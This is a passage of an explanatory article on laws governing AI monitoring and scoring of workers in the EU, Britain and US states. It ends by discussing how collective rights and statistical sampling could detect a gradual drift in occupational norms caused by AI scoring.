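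The Platform Work Directive gives platform workers broader protection than the AI Act's ban, which covers only emotions inferred from biometric data. The directive forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a worker's emotional state. For example, a platform's app may not rate a courier's mood from text messages, though the AI Act's ban doesn't stop an ordinary employer from doing so.

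### Britain and the US states

Britain has no specific AI law. It relies on general principles that existing regulators apply in their own sectors. Pannini and Benassi consider this too weak for call centers where AI scores the agents, and they want a legal requirement for meaningful human oversight. British agents do have some rights under data protection and employment law, including protection from discrimination if a system marks down an accent associated with their ethnic origin.

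American states have passed narrower laws. California's Assembly Bill 701, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of their quotas and of what may happen if they miss them. It also bars quotas that prevent workers from taking required breaks or using the bathroom. Illinois's House Bill 3773, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline. It also requires employers to tell workers when they use AI for such decisions.

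Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California bill, Senate Bill 7, in October 2025. The "No Robo Bosses Act" would have required employers to notify workers about automated decision systems and barred them from relying solely on one to discipline or dismiss someone. Newsom objected that the notice requirements would cover even innocuous tools.

### Who would notice a change in a whole occupation?

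These laws mostly protect individuals from unfair decisions, but norms may drift without any. Suppose every call-center agent in a country adds one more sympathetic sentence to their calls each year. Nobody loses an account or a bonus, so nobody asks for a review. The evaluations required of platforms every two years could miss a similar change, because they concern the effects of individual decisions. A translation platform could truthfully report that it had suspended no one unfairly while all its translators adopted the same style.

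The AI Act comes closer in Article 15, which requires developers of high-risk systems to address feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. But this applies to systems that continue to learn after release, so a vendor that sells a fixed model and replaces it each quarter might argue that it is exempt. The article also concerns bias in the system's outputs, so a developer could comply without checking whether agents' idea of a good call had changed.

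Collective rights offer a better chance of detecting drift. Platform workers' representatives will receive the criteria and their relative importance each time a platform changes them. A union that kept these documents from several platforms for ten years could see whether the standards were changing or becoming more alike. Its experts could also ask a platform to keep a fixed sample of work. The disclosures would show what the platforms rewarded, but the union would still have to find out what workers had come to believe.

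The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that may extend some of these rights to ordinary employment. It had not published the proposal by December 1, according to EFBWW, a federation of building workers' unions. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess a system's risks to workers' autonomy and collective rights before they introduce it and for as long as they use it. These assessments could include drift if the requirements were written to include it, but each would still cover only one employer.

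To detect a change across an occupation, someone would have to compare many employers over many years. A statistical agency could collect a few hundred calls from each of several companies, remove the personal details, and pay people with no experience of AI scoring to mark old and new calls together every three years. The agency would need the power to make companies share their recordings. It would also need to start soon, because companies that score every call have few recordings left from before the scoring began, and data protection rules will eventually require them to delete those.
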